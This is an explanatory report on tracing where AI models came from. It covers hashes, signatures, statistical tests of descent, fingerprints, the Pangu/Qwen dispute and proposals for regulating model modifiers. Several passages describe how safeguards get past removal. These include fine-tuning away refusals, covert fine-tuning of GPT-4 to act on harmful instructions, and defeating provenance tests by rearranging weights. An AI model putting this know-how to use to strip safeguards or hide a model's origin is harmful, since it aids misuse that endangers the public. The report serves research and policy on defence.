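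If a developer publishes the hash of a model's weight file, anyone who finds a file on a forum or a seized laptop can compute its hash and compare the two. A match shows that the file is an exact copy, even if someone has renamed it. But changing even one weight produces a hash that bears no resemblance to the original. If someone changed one of a model's 7 billion weights from 0.021 to 0.022, users would almost certainly notice no difference, but an investigator with only the two hashes couldn't tell the modified copy from an unrelated model.

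Lan and colleagues describe the same weakness in storage systems that hash whole files. Changing one byte changes the file's hash, so comparing hashes can't reveal what two versions have in common. Some systems therefore hash each table of weights separately. A large model has hundreds of these tables, and some may stay the same when the model is modified.

| What the modifier does | Hash of the whole file | Hashes of the separate tables |
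|---|---|---|
| Renames the file | Same | All the same |
| Changes one weight | Different | All but one the same |
| Fine-tunes some tables and freezes the rest | Different | Frozen tables the same |
| Fine-tunes every table | Different | All different |
| Quantizes the weights | Different | Nearly all different |

If two models contain an identical large table of trained weights, they almost certainly have a common origin, because separate training runs wouldn't produce the same millions of numbers. The match doesn't show which model came first. Someone who knows about this method can also defeat it by changing one number in every table. Statistical tests of descent avoid this problem by measuring how similar the weights are instead of looking for exact matches.

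### Signed models

A published hash is useful only if the reader gets the right one, and an intruder who replaces a model on a website could also replace the hash next to it. Cryptographic signatures address this problem. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any size or format. Staff at Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer developed the tool through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

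As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the signer's software hashes every file in the model and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. A user who downloads the model runs the software to recompute the hashes, compare them with the manifest and check the signature against the signer's public key. The check fails if any file has changed since the signing.

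The user also needs to know whose key signed the model. Signers can use an ordinary key pair or a certificate they issue to themselves, but anybody can put any name on a self-issued certificate. Sigstore, a third option, ties the signature to an account with an identity provider. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a user checking a model against both the claimed identity and the provider that vouches for it. This check establishes which account signed the model, but the account may not reveal who the person behind it is.

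Model signing has support from large companies. When OpenSSF (2025) introduced a formal signing specification in June 2025, it thanked contributors at Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Intel, among others. Their support doesn't show how many published models are signed, and someone who modifies a model can choose not to sign it.

Suppose the Polish hobbyist from the invented chain in the first section signs the merged model but leaves the base-model field blank. When the programmer in Kenya downloads it, the valid signature shows that the hobbyist's account signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show which two models were merged. The signature would still be valid if the hobbyist had falsely written on the model card that the model was trained from scratch, because the software checks only whether the card has changed.

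A signature doesn't prove authorship either. The hobbyist could download someone else's model, delete the original signature, and sign the unchanged weights. But a signed false claim has some value as evidence, because the hobbyist would find it hard to argue later that somebody else had edited the card, and an investigator would have an account to start from.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a structured list of a product's components. Software companies use these lists to find, for example, which programs contain a library with a newly discovered security flaw. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes CycloneDX as an extended standard that includes model metadata, training datasets and dependencies, and cites an AI and dataset profile for SPDX.

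Unlike a typical model card, a bill of materials can give the hash of each component as well as its name. In the invented chain, the Kenyan programmer would list the Polish merge and its hash, the hobbyist would list both parents of the merge, and the Brazilian researcher would list the Korean base. The Canadian clinic could then follow the records back to the original developer and compare the published files with the hashes at each step. If someone found a dangerous flaw in the Korean model, the clinic could learn that its own model might be affected. A hash of the clinic's model alone couldn't connect it to any of its ancestors.

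The hashes show exactly which files each modifier named, but not whether the modifier used those files or named all of them. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif notes that SPDX and CycloneDX document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Signing the bill of materials would protect it from later changes, but if the hobbyist had listed only one of the two parents, the bill would have a valid signature and still omit the other.

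Automatic records would probably prevent many of the omissions that come from neglect. Google (2025) wants to extend signing to datasets and eventually to tamper-proof metadata, with the training software doing the work so that developers needn't change their code. If that software recorded the hash of every model it loaded, someone modifying a model would have to make an effort to leave out the model they started from. But somebody who strips a model's safeguards and wants to conceal its origin could use different software.

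Users also need the model's files to check any of these records. Customers of Composer 2 received only answers from Cursor's servers, so they had nothing to hash and no signed weights to verify. Sharif proposes adding a signature to each answer that ties it to a particular model version and its training data, but notes that no production system does this.

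## Can a test show that one model was built from another?

A statistical test can often show that two models are related, even if the modifier left the base-model field blank or filled it in falsely. The evidence is strongest when the tester has both models' weights, and weaker when the tester can only send questions to the suspect model. Distillation is especially hard to show, because the new model need not share any weights with the old one.

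### Comparing answers

A tester with the same access as any paying customer can compare two models' answers without seeing either model's weights. Fine-tuning usually changes only some of a model's behaviour, so a derivative tends to continue a sentence as its base would. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test based on this tendency. The test is intended for cases such as a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained its own from scratch.

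The tester picks a large number of short prompts at random and avoids those with an obvious continuation. Almost any model will follow "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement on that prompt means nothing. The tester sends every prompt to both models and compares only the next token (a word or word fragment) that each one produces. With $T$ prompts, the similarity of the two models is

$$\mu = \frac{\text{number of prompts with the same next token}}{T}$$

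No value of $\mu$ proves descent by itself, since unrelated models also agree some of the time. The tester therefore measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which do similar work to the base but are known not to be the suspect's ancestors. For each control model $i$, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the base no more often than with that control, or $\mu \le \mu_i$. A z-test then gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true.

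Suppose the suspect agrees with the base on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. That gap is four standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.00003. With only 300 prompts, the same gap would be about 1.3 standard errors and the p-value about 0.10, which is too weak to rely on.

Each control model adds another comparison, which raises the chance that at least one will give a misleading result. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which sorts the p-values and sets the strictest limit for the smallest. With ten controls and an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/10, or 0.005. The next must be no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester declares the suspect a derivative only if all ten p-values meet their limits.

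Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the true derivatives (its recall), and 90–95% of its positive results were right (its precision). In these trials the tester didn't know which base model to suspect. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100% and recall was about the same.

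Using more prompts finds more derivatives but also wrongly flags more unrelated models. On the benchmark of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts make the test sensitive to fainter resemblances, some of which exist only because two developers used similar data. The 5% error limit covers bad luck in the choice of prompts, but not this kind of resemblance. Two independent medical models, for example, may give similar answers because both learned medicine. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that independently trained models can even behave more like each other than real derivatives behave like their base models.

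The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which contained a more varied set of models. A coding model needs other coding models as controls, or the ordinary resemblance between coding models will be mistaken for evidence that one was built from another. The researchers also assumed that whoever modified the model wasn't trying to hide anything, and they accept that deliberately altering a model's answers could weaken the test.

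### Comparing weights

Someone who has both models' weight files can look for much stronger evidence. This is possible for models on a hosting platform or a seized laptop, but not for a model like Composer 2, which outsiders can only query.

Before training, the developer's software fills the model's tables with random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of internal units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two units along with all their connections would not change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect similar units to be in the same positions in two models trained from separate random starts. Fine-tuning leaves the units where they are, so a derivative has the same arrangement as its base.

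Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to test whether two models had independent random starts. Their software takes the same layer from both models and pairs up the units so that the partners are as similar as possible overall. It then checks whether the partners have the same positions. If $\pi(i)$ is the position of unit $i$'s partner and there are $h$ units, the rank correlation is

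$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose a layer has four units. If their partners are at positions 1, 2, 3, 4, then $r = 1$. If the partners are at positions 2, 4, 1, 3, the squared differences add up to 10, so $r = 0$. Four units would line up perfectly by luck one time in 24, but for thousands of units the chance is negligible.

The test's p-value is exact whatever data the two developers used, which avoids the main weakness of comparing answers. The tester can also choose the false positive rate, the share of unrelated pairs wrongly flagged. A cut-off of 0.001 should flag about one unrelated pair in a thousand.

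Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the derivatives, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for the base, Llama 2. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2-70B.

The exact test assumes that whoever modified the model kept its original layout. Someone can defeat it by deliberately rearranging the model's internals, and it doesn't apply to models with different architectures. The researchers therefore built a second test, which first aligns the two models' units by how they respond to the same inputs. This test doesn't give exact p-values, but on 141 independent pairs its output was distributed much as real p-values would be. For every related pair the output was almost zero, even after the researchers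 had retrained entire layers from scratch. The test can also show where parts of a model came from. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had cut down to make two smaller models.

*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) describes a method for comparing two models' weights in less than an hour on an ordinary PC. It starts with the tables that represent the vocabulary, using the tokens the two models share, and works even if someone has changed the list of tokens. The method found no significant link between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which have similar architectures but separate origins.

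Zhang also trained four small models from two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. The method linked models that shared starting weights, even when they were trained on different data, but not models that shared only a dataset. A match is therefore good evidence that the weights have a common origin, but it doesn't prove that anyone copied a finished model.

### Traces of the training order

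A language model memorizes text it was trained on late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of erased writing remain under the new text. A derivative keeps faint traces of the order of its base model's training data, and the base model's developer can look for them.

The developer takes a sample of training texts and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. If the suspect is a derivative, the probabilities should tend to be higher for texts that came later in the base model's training. To judge whether a correlation between probability and training order could be luck, the developer can shuffle the order at random 999 times and recalculate the correlation each time. If the real order gives a stronger correlation than every shuffled one, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.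 For this version of the test, a formula can give a p-value without the shuffling.

The test works because developers normally shuffle their training data. An independent model has no way to reflect that random order, even if it was trained on the same texts. The correlation in a derivative is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes unmistakable over enough examples.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose training data are public. The p-value was at most about one in a hundred million for all but six of them. The three weakest results among the Pythia derivatives came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their makers had in effect hidden the ancestry by damaging the models. Testing a derivative took about 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo, and the method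 also worked when the suspect model returned text without probabilities.

The test also showed that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, was almost certainly trained on a different version of the dataset than its documentation states.

Few outsiders could run this test on a typical open-weight model, because they would need its training data in the original order. Developers may withhold this data for copyright or commercial reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers release the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. Without the order, a regulator would have to rely on the original developer to run the test, and that developer may have a financial interest in the result.

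Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from its writing alone, as someone might want to do with posts from an anonymous account. One approach looks for phrases that match the training data. It needed 1.28 million tokens, close to a million words, to reach a median p-value of 0.025, even for an unmodified Pythia model. They conclude that this approach is infeasible for short texts such as social media posts.

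Another approach repeats the last part of the base model's training several times in different orders, then checks whether the text being tested fits the original model better than the retrained copies. For tiny models, 320 tokens of text could be enough to get a p-value below 0.001. For a version of OLMo with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.0014, but the results varied widely. In the experiments on tiny models, the test lost power once the modifier had fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original training run used. The retraining is also expensive for the developer.

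### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model in advance, usually a secret question to which the model gives an unusual answer. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two older schemes. One uses eight queries made of random characters and counts a single planted answer as a match. The other uses 1,024 questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany, and requires a minimum number of planted answers. The tester needs the secret questions and must be able to query the suspect model, but doesn't need its weights.

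Researchers disagree about how well these marks last. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging quickly erased two older kinds, including a version of the random-character scheme, while the paper's own fingerprint was still detected nearly 100% of the time. In *DNF* (2026), the random-character scheme held up well under merging and stayed at 100% after two more rounds of fine-tuning, while another scheme fell to 0%. The experiments used different models, and each paper promotes its own new method. A developer who planted one of the older fingerprints can't assume it will survive.

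A fingerprint can also arise without planning. Zhang notes that in the Llama3-V case, investigators used ancient Chinese oracle-bone inscriptions as the questions and the corresponding modern characters as the answers. Very few models could have learned to read these inscriptions, so a model that could was probably a copy.

Watermarks mark a model's text, not the model itself. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which a secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists and the software makes the model slightly favour words from one of them. Someone with the key can check whether a long passage contains suspiciously many of those words. But the software usually adds the watermark as it chooses each word, so a person who runs downloaded weights can use software that doesn't add one. Rewording the text can also remove the watermark. The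 paper also cites work in which attackers imitated a provider's watermark to make that provider look responsible.

### Further training, merging, compression and distillation

Methods published in 2026 are more reliable after ordinary modifications, although most of the tests are on fairly small models. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two older weight-based fingerprints matched the original noticeably less well after heavy fine-tuning, while the paper's own method gave similarity scores close to 1, a perfect match, for every fine-tuned model. Its scores also remained stable after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights or structures. The method in *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares models' patterns of attention, was stable after pruning too, in tests covering models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

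*Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses a coarse measure to decide whether two models share a base and a finer one to gauge how much has changed. The researchers compressed a Qwen model to 8 and 4 bits per weight and, in separate tests, pruned up to 30% of its weights. The coarse measure never fell below 0.999. The finer measure fell after 4-bit compression and heavier pruning, so it may help show how severely a model was altered. The coarse measure also survived merging, but that test merged two variants of the same Qwen model, and merging models from different families would be a harder case.

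Other methods use features that a modifier can't easily change. *Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, makes a compact fingerprint from products of the weight tables. These products stay the same under certain rearrangements. *AWM* pairs up parts of the weight tables, much as Zhu and colleagues pair up units, and needs no extra training.

A fingerprint that gives modified copies of a model a similarity score of 0.99 is useless if unrelated models also score 0.99. Testers therefore need to compare scores for known derivatives with scores for unrelated models, preferably ones with the same architecture and similar training data.

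Reports that a fingerprint "survives" distillation need careful reading. *Who Built This Model?* examined a model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from its larger model, R1. The researchers compared the distilled model with the Qwen model, not with R1. Their score of almost 1 shows that the distilled model still resembles the base whose weights it started from, but not whether a tester could identify R1 as the teacher.

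Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if its training started from its own random weights, so a weight test that finds no link between the two is working as intended. Comparing the models' answers might reveal a resemblance, but this could also come from similar training data or from text by the teacher that the student's developer collected from the web. For now, the teacher's query logs, such as those Anthropic relied on, probably provide better evidence of distillation.

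### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a contested fingerprint led to a public accusation against Huawei. The company had released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted Yoon and colleagues' paper on GitHub. The paper claimed that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which means expanding a smaller model into a larger one and training it further. Pangu has 72 billion weights, according to TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

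Yoon and colleagues used a simple fingerprint. In each layer of a model, they calculated how widely the numbers were spread in each of the four tables that control attention, the mechanism by which the model relates words to one another. This gave four curves across the layers of each model, which they rescaled and compared between models. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, where 1 would mean curves of identical shape. Most other pairs in the study scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

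Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had developed and trained the model independently, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global reports that the lab also said its developers had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Permission to reuse code does not settle whether the lab reused another model's weights, or whether it was allowed to.

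The paper soon disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found it in a web archive. According to TMTPost, some critics argued that the spread of the numbers isn't enough to show that two models are related. Their criticism is reasonable, because each curve has only one value per layer, and the correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between other models suggest that common design choices alone can make the curves look alike. Within the Qwen family, correlations reached 0.9, not far below the supposedly extraordinary figure for Pangu.

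In the method's favour, Yoon and colleagues found closely matching curves in known derivatives, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller one. In Zhang's later comparison of five methods, the same fingerprint found 99.2% of related pairs with a false positive rate of 1%. This makes it useful for screening, but it is hardly enough on its own to prove that a developer built on another's model.

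Zhang's own method gave a much more detailed match. He compared the two models' representations of 101,486 shared tokens and found that their internal units corresponded closely, with similar results in other parts of the models. The p-value was below $10^{-3{,}000{,}000}$. Zhang cautions that rounding errors make such extreme figures unreliable, but even a far larger p-value would rule out coincidence. In August 2025 he concluded that Pangu reused Qwen's weights, partly because Qwen had come out about nine months earlier. A later version of the paper lists Pangu's origin as unclear.

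The second analysis makes it hard to dismiss a common origin for at least some of the weights, despite Huawei's denial. It doesn't establish how those weights got into Pangu or who knew about it. Yoon and colleagues went well beyond their statistics when they wrote that the model's main contributors were probably aware of misconduct.

### Searching everything or testing a few suspects

A test that looks accurate in the laboratory can produce mostly false alarms when an investigator applies it to a whole hosting platform. Suppose a platform has 2,000,000 models, of which 1,000 descend from a particular base. A test with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 950 of the descendants, but it would also wrongly flag about 20,000 other models. These rates are plausible, since the five methods in Zhang's comparison had recalls from 37% to 100% at the same false positive rate.

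The test finds 950 of the 1,000 descendants. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,999,000 models, or 19,990. The investigator gets a list of 20,940 models, of which only 950 (4.5%) are descendants. A person whose model is on the list therefore very probably did not use that base, even though the test is right about 99% of the time.

The same test is far more useful when other evidence has already narrowed the field. In terms of odds,

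$$\text{odds after a match} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}} = \text{odds before} \times 95$$

For a model picked at random from the platform, the odds that it is a descendant are 1 to 1,999 before testing and only about 1 to 21 after a match. If an investigator has ten suspect models and good reason to think that exactly one is a descendant, the odds for each start at 1 to 9, and a match raises them to more than 10 to 1.

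| What the investigator tests | Expected correct matches | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000,000 models | 950 | 19,990 | 4.5% |
| The 20,940 flagged models again, with a second test whose errors are independent | About 903 | About 200 | 82% |
| Ten suspects, one of them a descendant | 0.95 | 0.09 | 91% |
| Two suspects, one of them a descendant | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% |

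The second row holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both compare answers, both may well wrongly flag a model that was built independently but trained on similar data. An investigator would do better to compare answers first and then weights.

The 90–95% precision that Nikolić and colleagues report also depends on how common derivatives were among the models they tested. In their larger benchmark, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives, so even a random guess that a model was a derivative would usually have been right. On a platform where one model in 2,000 descends from the base in question, the same test could have far lower precision.

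Weight tests can avoid much of the problem with a stricter cut-off. For 95% of the matches in the full search to be correct, with 950 descendants still found, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 40,000. Zhang recommends a p-value cut-off of $2 \times 10^{-23}$, at which chance would produce practically no false matches among two million models. The remaining errors would come from other causes, such as faulty assumptions or models that started from the same random weights.

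Time is another constraint. At an hour per comparison, a single PC would need about 228 years to check two million models, although 2,000 PCs could do it in six weeks. Compact fingerprints such as those of Wang and colleagues should make a search faster, because a platform could calculate each model's fingerprint once and reuse it in every comparison.

### What a match is worth as evidence

A strong match between two weight files can be excellent evidence that the models share an origin. Other experts can rerun the test on the same files, which matters if the first tester works for the company making the accusation. Evidence from training order or secret questions is harder to check independently, because the original developer has to reveal some of the information behind it.

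A p-value of one in a hundred million means that a match this strong would be that unlikely if the two models were unrelated. It is not the probability that the accused is innocent. The accused may still have a good explanation for the match, such as a licence like the one Cursor had for Kimi K2.5.

Most of these tests also can't show which of two related models was built from the other. Zhang's method gives the same result whichever model is treated as the original, so an investigator needs release dates or other records to work out which came first. Two derivatives of the same base will also match each other, even if their makers worked independently. In the invented chain from the first section, a test could link the Canadian clinic's file to the Korean base model, but the Brazilian and Polish versions would probably match too. Finding the clinic's immediate supplier would require a finer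 comparison or a download record.

The lack of a match is weaker evidence than a match, because a comparison of answers with 80–90% recall misses 10–20% of derivatives even when nobody is trying to hide them. Someone who modifies a model and tries to defeat the test is more likely to escape detection.

None of the tests identifies the person who used a model. If 10,000 people download the same model with its safeguards removed and one uses it in an attack, all 10,000 copies will match the base model equally well. Investigators would need account records, payment records or seized devices to find the attacker.

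## Should the law regulate the original developer or the person who modifies the model?

Lawmakers who want to reduce the risks of modified models can put duties on modifiers or on original developers, or they can pass no new rules and rely on the courts and voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues compare these three options with the EU and UK in mind, and note that governments can combine them. They recommend regulating original developers first and adding duties for a small group of modifiers only if they prove necessary. For open-weight models, this plan depends on developers making weights that stay safe after someone else alters them, which they can so far do only in part.

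### Three options

Modifiers are the obvious people to regulate, since they make the dangerous change. If an original developer trains a model to refuse questions about chemical weapons and a modifier removes the refusals with further training, a regulator with power over only the original developer can't order the modifier to stop. Clear duties would also help modifiers who want to behave responsibly but don't know what the law requires.

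These duties could be light. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could add to the developer's technical documentation instead of writing new documents. Or the modifier could show that the altered model still fits the developer's safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough to use. A law could also ban specific acts, such as fine-tuning a model on data about chemical, biological or nuclear materials.

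The main difficulty with regulating people who modify models is how many of them there are. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models, grew from just over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. A regulator would need about 2,000 full-time staff for a year to spend one hour on each of the 3.2 million models that Hugging Face listed in October 2026. Compliance would also cost start-ups proportionally more than large companies. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore rules they thought nobody would enforce.

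Many people who modify a model also can't tell whether they have made it more dangerous. They may weaken its safeguards by accident, and those who fine-tune a closed model through an API can't inspect its weights.

Original developers are fewer and richer than modifiers, and they know their models better. A law could require them to check who their customers are, watch for harmful fine-tuning, limit what customers can change, and leave a margin in their safety assessments for improvements modifiers might make. Many developers say they already do some of this, so a law would largely extend existing practice to the rest.

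But a developer that is held responsible for other people's changes may forbid useful ones, or store customers' chat logs for longer. It could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do. Most of these measures also require the developer to host the model, and even then they can fail. Williams and colleagues cite researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service until it acted on harmful instructions.

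The remaining option is to pass no new rules. Under tort law, people can already sue anyone whose carelessness harms them. Courts can apply tort law to dangers that no legislator foresaw, and they act only on harm that has happened, which lowers the risk of overregulation. Governments can also publish voluntary guidance quickly and use it to try out requirements before making them compulsory.

A victim would have to prove that a particular developer or modifier was careless and that this caused the injury, although the developer holds most of the relevant information. Few such cases would succeed, since investigators have rarely connected an injury to a modified model. Courts could make them easier by presuming the defendant responsible unless it proves otherwise. Weil (2024) goes further in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, arguing that creators of the most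 capable ("frontier") models should be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm their models cause even if they had been careful. In October 2026, a U.S. House Democrat proposed draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### What Williams and colleagues recommend

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for everyone. It would advise modifiers, for example, to work only with models whose developers publish documentation and accept incident reports. The law would then require original developers to consider how other people might modify a model, identify which changes would make it unacceptably dangerous, and put safeguards in place where feasible. Meanwhile, governments would investigate whether modified models had caused actual harm. If enough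 harm occurred despite the guidance and the duties on developers, the case for regulating modifiers would be stronger.

They also sketch how such a law might work. It would cover a modifier only if the base model was already regulated. The modifier would have duties after knowingly making a significant change to the safeguards, or after making any other change if there was reason to think it could create an unacceptable risk. Such a reason might be a warning from the original developer, much greater ability in a dangerous field, or heavy use of computing power. These modifiers would register with the authorities and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had taken steps to reduce it.

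Under these rules, the Brazilian researcher who fine-tuned a model on medical texts in the first section's invented chain would probably have no duties. Someone who stripped the refusals from GLM-5.3 probably would, if the law covered GLM-5.3. But many of the small stripped models on Hugging Face come from base models that a law on the most powerful systems would not cover. The image generators that people have adapted to depict real women probably do too. The rules would therefore miss the modifications with the clearest victims, and governments would need other laws for them, such as Britain's proposed offence on models optimised to produce child abuse images.

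The sketch also relies on modifiers to judge their own work, and those who remove safeguards for criminal purposes are the least likely to register. Prosecutors could still charge them under the rule if investigators were able to identify them.

### Can safeguards survive modification?

Modifiers can remove refusals easily because refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. Developers have tried to prevent this with tamper-resistant training, in which they simulate attempts to retrain the model, then adjust its weights so that those attempts fail. But an attacker can choose a method the developer didn't simulate. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports that safeguards added after the main training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one adjustment of the weights.

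To keep models from learning potentially dangerous biology, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about it from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had missed. This was more than ten times better than the earlier methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

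The resistance is impressive but the attack is still affordable. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the largest attack needed about

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A data-centre chip running at 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about nine hours. Collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist text would probably be harder than paying for the chip. An attacker may not need to retrain the model anyway, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or let them find with a search tool.

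Filtering has worked less well for hacking. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably partly because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot's customers want, whereas a biological weapon depends more on specialist facts that few customers would miss. The 81% is also the score of the model as Moonshot released it, before anyone has trained it on the missing material.

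Developers can also test how dangerous a model would become if someone modified it for malicious use. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, staff fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI did this under its own framework, without outside oversight, and that the standard moves. The moving standard is a serious problem with any comparison to existing models, since ten releases could each be slightly more dangerous than the last and all pass. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

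A law could require all three companies to run such tests, if it could be enforced against them, and could set a fixed limit on the danger. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall weights after their release, so the law would have to apply before publication. With open weights, the original developer's duty is therefore mostly to filter, test and decide carefully whether to publish.

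### The American dispute over open weights

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day federal review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in Bloomberg Government. Two months later, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the administration's guidelines exempted open-weight models made by US companies. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check the terms of the exemption.

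The exemption is odd if the review is meant to catch dangerous models before the public gets them, since open-weight models are the ones a developer can't withdraw after release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including them. It considers the objection that testing an open model is pointless because criminals will use a version without guardrails, which modifiers can sometimes make in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic. The model answered, but the test didn't show whether its answer would have worked.

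The article replies that people can also remove the safety features of closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. This is true, but the developer of a closed model can shut down a user's account, and distillation produces a different and often weaker model. A better reply is that government reviewers could remove the safety features themselves and test the resulting model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

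Congress has considered much stronger measures, mostly written with closed models in mind. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A developer can't shut down a model on other people's computers, so if the bill applied to open weights without an exception, it would in practice bar American companies from publishing the weights of any model it covered.

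Obernolte and Trahan first proposed a broad bill that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July they narrowed it to the FRONTIER Act. The Act would require anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Few modifiers would come near that threshold with their own training. If the original training took exactly $10^{26}$ operations, fine-tuning with 1% as much compute would take $10^{24}$, so the bill would cover the modifier only if the count included the base model's training.

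In September, Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers had taken reasonable steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government could also block the release of some models, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not yet published any text. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

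*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three competing bills that were under discussion in early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff working inside AI companies | Models must meet federal safety standards; the commerce secretary can block those that seem unacceptably dangerous |
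| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers of advanced models need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

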